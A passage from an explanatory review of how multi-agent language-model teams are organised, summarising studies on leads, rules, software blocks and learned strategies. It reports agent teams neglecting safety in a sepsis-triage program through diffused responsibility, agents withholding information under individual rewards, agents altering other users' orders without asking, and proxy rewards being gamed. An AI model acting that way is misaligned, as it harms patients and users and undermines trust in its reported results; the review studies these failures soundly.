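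| Stable mediocre routine | Changing alone lowers the score | Script a joint change; see if the score rises | Train first without the mismatch penalty |
| Rising score, falling true result | Flawed proxy reward | Check a measure kept out of training | Correct the proxy and retrain |

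## Changing the organisation instead of the reward

A designer who finds one of these faults may not be able to retrain the agents, because many teams consist of existing language models that users can instruct but not train. The designer can still change the team's organisation: who leads, what each agent is responsible for, which rules the agents follow and what the software lets them do. Sometimes this fixes the fault without a new reward. In the earlier sharing example, each agent did better by withholding its information. If the software accepted an agent's answer only after the agent had sent that information, agents could no longer answer while withholding it, and the rewards could stay as they were.

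A team's organisation can also cause it to fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) derives 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of teams at work and sorts them into three groups, one of which covers flaws in the system's design.

### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when several people's agents share something that cannot satisfy everyone. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings:

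- Researchers' agents share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers' agents each have to fix a code change and get it through shared test machines before a release deadline, a set-up called a merge queue.
- Patients' agents book urgent appointments at a full clinic by moving routine ones.
- Personal assistants place a joint food order or book a trip, and one user has made a request that affects the others.

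In each setting, a single agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the rest. The separate agents had no common goal, so their instructions resembled individual rewards more than a team reward. These are the results for two of the five models:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
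| Token budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked, moved patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order: request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The clinic comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because the researchers had selected scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle. The other gaps are too large to dismiss.

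With the token budget, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, which either controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size. With an added instruction to rank jobs by value, they also beat the single agent when there were four or eight users. However, every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent was only told to do its best for everyone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer objective, which a new reward would also provide.

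The merge queue separates the two effects better. In its hardest scenario, four code changes needed 130 minutes on one test machine and only 105 minutes remained, so the best plan was to drop the least important change. The scores are percentages of what that plan would achieve:

| Organisation | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79 | 79 |
| Team without a lead | 65 | 55 |
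| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a written charter, no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Team given a priority order, no lead | 97 | 67 |
| Same, with instructions to drop the last change | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and team given the priority order | 45 | 67 |
| Same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95 | 96 |

Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse, perhaps because waiting for the lead's decisions used up time needed for the tests. The charter's instructions to treat the four changes as one release and agree on an order early helped Opus 5 but made little difference to Sonnet 5. Giving the agents a priority order helped most, although Sonnet 5 also needed an explicit instruction to drop something. But with the priority order, the team was given a judgement it had failed to make itself, and the single agent never received that order. The versions with a priority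 order also had only four or five runs each, so a difference such as 97 against 83 may be due to chance.

In the clinic, the main problem was a failure to act. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. Later his daughter, calling a different agent about her inhaler, mentions that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. In 80% of the cases where facts were scattered like this and Opus 5's team failed the patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent three instructions: don't offer an urgent patient an alternative to a visit today, act on what you hear about a patient from another caller, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. These rates are higher than the single agent's,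 though the single agent might also have improved with the same instructions.

The group orders failed for a more mechanical reason. In at least 94% of completed orders, the user's request had reached the mailbox of the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The researchers took runs that had failed and repeated them with different changes:

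| Change | Opus 5, request honoured | Sonnet 5, request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The first row is the baseline because many failures were bad luck and disappeared on a second try. Compared with that baseline, adding a lead made no difference, while the block on ordering added about 30 points.

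Written house rules were less dependable than software that refuses an order, because an agent can ignore its instructions. In a separate set of new runs, the rules raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. One rule forbade changing another person's items without first asking that person's agent, yet more than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items came before that agent had sent any message.

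### Naming an agent responsible for safety

The clinic's agents shared a calendar but served different patients. Agents with a common goal can also leave important work undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated an earlier finding from *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues). It compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

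In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between the two goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

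Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A designer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from how its model behaves as a single agent, or from how the same team behaves on another task.

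Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder was responsible for one part of the program, so the team was less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients and fix it. To measure this, the researchers estimated how much higher a single agent scored than a team, then repeated the estimate controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. The difference shrank from 24 points to 4, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

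That figure is probably less precise than it looks. The language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The association also does not prove that the missing tests caused the low scores. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

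The interventions are better evidence, because the researchers changed the organisation and kept the model and the task the same. They found that:

- a group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat in the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall;
- having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems;
- making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either;
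- naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped in most cases;
- a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work gave a smaller and less consistent improvement;
- the lead and the specification together were the most reliable, and in the sepsis task they brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

The lead and the specification seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested and fixed more. The specification barely changed how often teams tested or fixed, but it probably made each coder more cautious. That would explain why the effects of the two add together.

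In this experiment, a higher safety score necessarily meant higher costs. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the target, but a team that saved more money was also pursuing a goal it had been given. The interventions therefore made teams' choices more like a single agent's, but not necessarily better. All five models also came from one company. The researchers found a similar pattern in a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. With Opus 4.1, a team that included an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, though most of the newer models showed little gap between teams and single agents.

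### Work that agents cannot do separately

Adding a leader or a set of roles can also make no visible difference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, some had prescribed roles such as programming and play-testing, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work. All three kinds of group produced bad games that ran too fast for people and had baffling interfaces. The agents had poor judgement about what makes a game playable, and the chief executive's was no better because it ran on the same model.

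The choice of model had a clearer effect on how the agents worked together. Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but completed few of them, largely because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only those running on Sonnet 5 both shared code and got it accepted. These figures average over the three kinds of group, so they could hide some effect of the roles or the executive. Still, they suggest that training can change how agents cooperate in ways that a paragraph of instructions may not.

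Anthropic also tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all the agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts showing that the other was better were known only to individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts and getting the group to believe them.

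This resembles the number-sorting task, in which Jha and colleagues used a team reward to teach agents to announce what they knew. A rule that every agent must post its private facts before the discussion starts might get agents to do this without training, but Anthropic did not test one. The rule alone would not be enough, because the other agents also have to give enough weight to a fact that only one agent reports. Anthropic notes that human institutions handle this by changing incentives. For example, people who lie risk damaging their reputation. An agent that remembers nothing between tasks has no reputation to lose, so copying the institution would do little unless the designer also gave agents a lasting record and a reason to care about it.

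### Letting a team learn its own organisation

In all these experiments, people wrote the roles and rules. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, had a team develop its own. The team, made up of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, learned a set of written strategies while the models' parameters stayed fixed. Each strategy divides a conversation into phases and specifies who takes part in each phase, for how many rounds, in what role and with what information.

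The search worked like this:

1. The team tried to solve one of 15 mathematics problems.
2. One member, o3-mini, read the transcripts and results and proposed up to three changes to the strategy.
3. The team tried the new versions on the same problem, and repeated the process for six rounds.
4. Any version that solved the problem went on to a test on five others.
5. The researchers kept up to ten strategies that worked well together and froze them.

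This meant trying at most 270 new strategies, plus the tests on other problems. For a new problem, the team runs every strategy in the final set, and o3-mini picks the best-supported answer.

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified cases that the other two models missed, but it also made errors. One strategy learned through the search uses it to generate alternatives, then has only the other two models check them. A designer could have written this rule only after studying how these particular models behave together.

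Pappu and colleagues tested this team on five sets of mathematics and physics problems. A second team of three other models learned its strategies from 25 science questions and faced three sets of knowledge and logic questions. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Debate in three rounds | 52.7 | 70.2 |
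| Learned strategies, three copies of one model | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Mixture of Agents (separate answers, then a fixed process to combine them) | 57.3 | 71.2 |
| Learned strategies, one model playing every role | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Learned strategies, three different models | 66.7 | 72.8 |

The gain of 17.9 points over the strongest member overstates the benefit of teamwork, because the team used far more computation. With about the same computation as the team, one model playing every role in turn scored 58.7%, 8 points below the team. Three copies of that model did no better than one, so the improvement depended on having different models as well as learned strategies. The comparison with the two fixed methods did not control for computation, which may partly explain their lower scores.

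The team also beat a hypothetical selector, which would score 59.0% by picking a correct answer whenever any member found one alone. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the members together created solutions that none had produced alone. For example, in one transcript o3-mini found the right method for a problem but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked it. As a general measure, however, the comparison favours the team, because the selector gets one answer from each member while the team gets up to ten attempts. A member that fails once may succeed on another try.

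On knowledge and logic, the learned strategies were only 0.7 points ahead of one model playing every role, a difference that could easily be chance with 275 questions. The team had trouble recognising good answers. At least one of its attempts was correct for 87.9% of questions, but it chose a correct answer for only 72.8%. Across all eight sets of problems, the team's gain over its strongest member was larger where outside judges found it easier to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. This is a correlation over only eight data points, but it fits the earlier finding that best-of-N is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt.

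### What these studies leave open about rewards

All four studies took existing models and changed the instructions, the permissions or the flow of information. None varied the reward used in training, which the models' developers had chosen, so the studies cannot show that reward design fails or that organisation works better.

If an instruction fixes a problem, the agents were already able to do the right thing. The clinic agents could move a routine appointment, and the coders could test a whole program. A different reward might have taught them to do so without being told, but it might also have taught them something worse, such as moving appointments needlessly to earn credit for helping. To find out whether a lead is a substitute for a better reward, someone would have to train teams with an individual reward and with a team reward, and test each with and without a lead. If the lead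 helped only the teams with individual rewards, it would be a substitute, but if it helped both equally, the lead and the team reward would be solving different problems.

The results so far give some guidance on when to try changing the organisation first. It worked when the agents had the skill for a task but none had been assigned it, when people could state the right priorities in advance, and when software could enforce the crucial step. It did not make up for the agents' lack of judgement in the game, and a lead with no guidance did harm in the merge queue.

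### Fixed or learned organisation

The case for a fixed organisation is that it takes little work to set up and is easy to inspect. The most successful remedies for the clinic, the merge queue and the sepsis program were a few paragraphs of instructions. A designer can read them, change them the same day and see which instruction failed. An enforced rule, such as the block on ordering, also keeps working if the agents have odd motives. A learned organisation may be much harder to check. For instance, how Kimi K2.5 delegates is stored in the parameters of its orchestrator, where nobody can read it directly.

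But someone has to know what the fixed rules should be, and a rule that suits one model may not suit another, as the merge queue showed. Paliskara and colleagues add that nobody may be able to appoint a lead when agents from different owners share a workspace. Fixed designs have also performed poorly when nobody adapted them to the task. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent under the same conditions on ten benchmarks. At most one of the six was more accurate on average, and the other five were 2.6 to 11.3 points worse and generally used more resources.

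Lin found that a system which generated its workflow while it ran beat the strongest fixed team by more than 20 points on GAIA, a set of practical research questions. This supports adapting the organisation to the task, but Lin evaluated that system separately, and it may have had a stronger underlying model. The leaderless teams that Jha and colleagues trained are clearer evidence that learning can find a good routine, since nobody prescribed theirs.

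The strategies that Pappu and colleagues' team of agents learned are written in plain language, so a designer can read them, delete a bad one and keep the rest. This makes the choice less stark than it seems. However, the strategies take more computation to use, because the team runs up to ten of them on every problem, and they may go out of date when someone replaces a model whose weaknesses they were built around.

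A fixed rule is the obvious first choice for a known fault, such as unread messages or a program that nobody tests. Learning makes more sense when a task comes up often, nobody knows the best way to divide the work, and a reliable scorer exists. The scorer is essential because learning an organisation still requires choosing a reward. Pappu and colleagues' search kept the strategies that led to correct answers, but with a faulty answer key it would have kept the strategies that best matched the key's errors.
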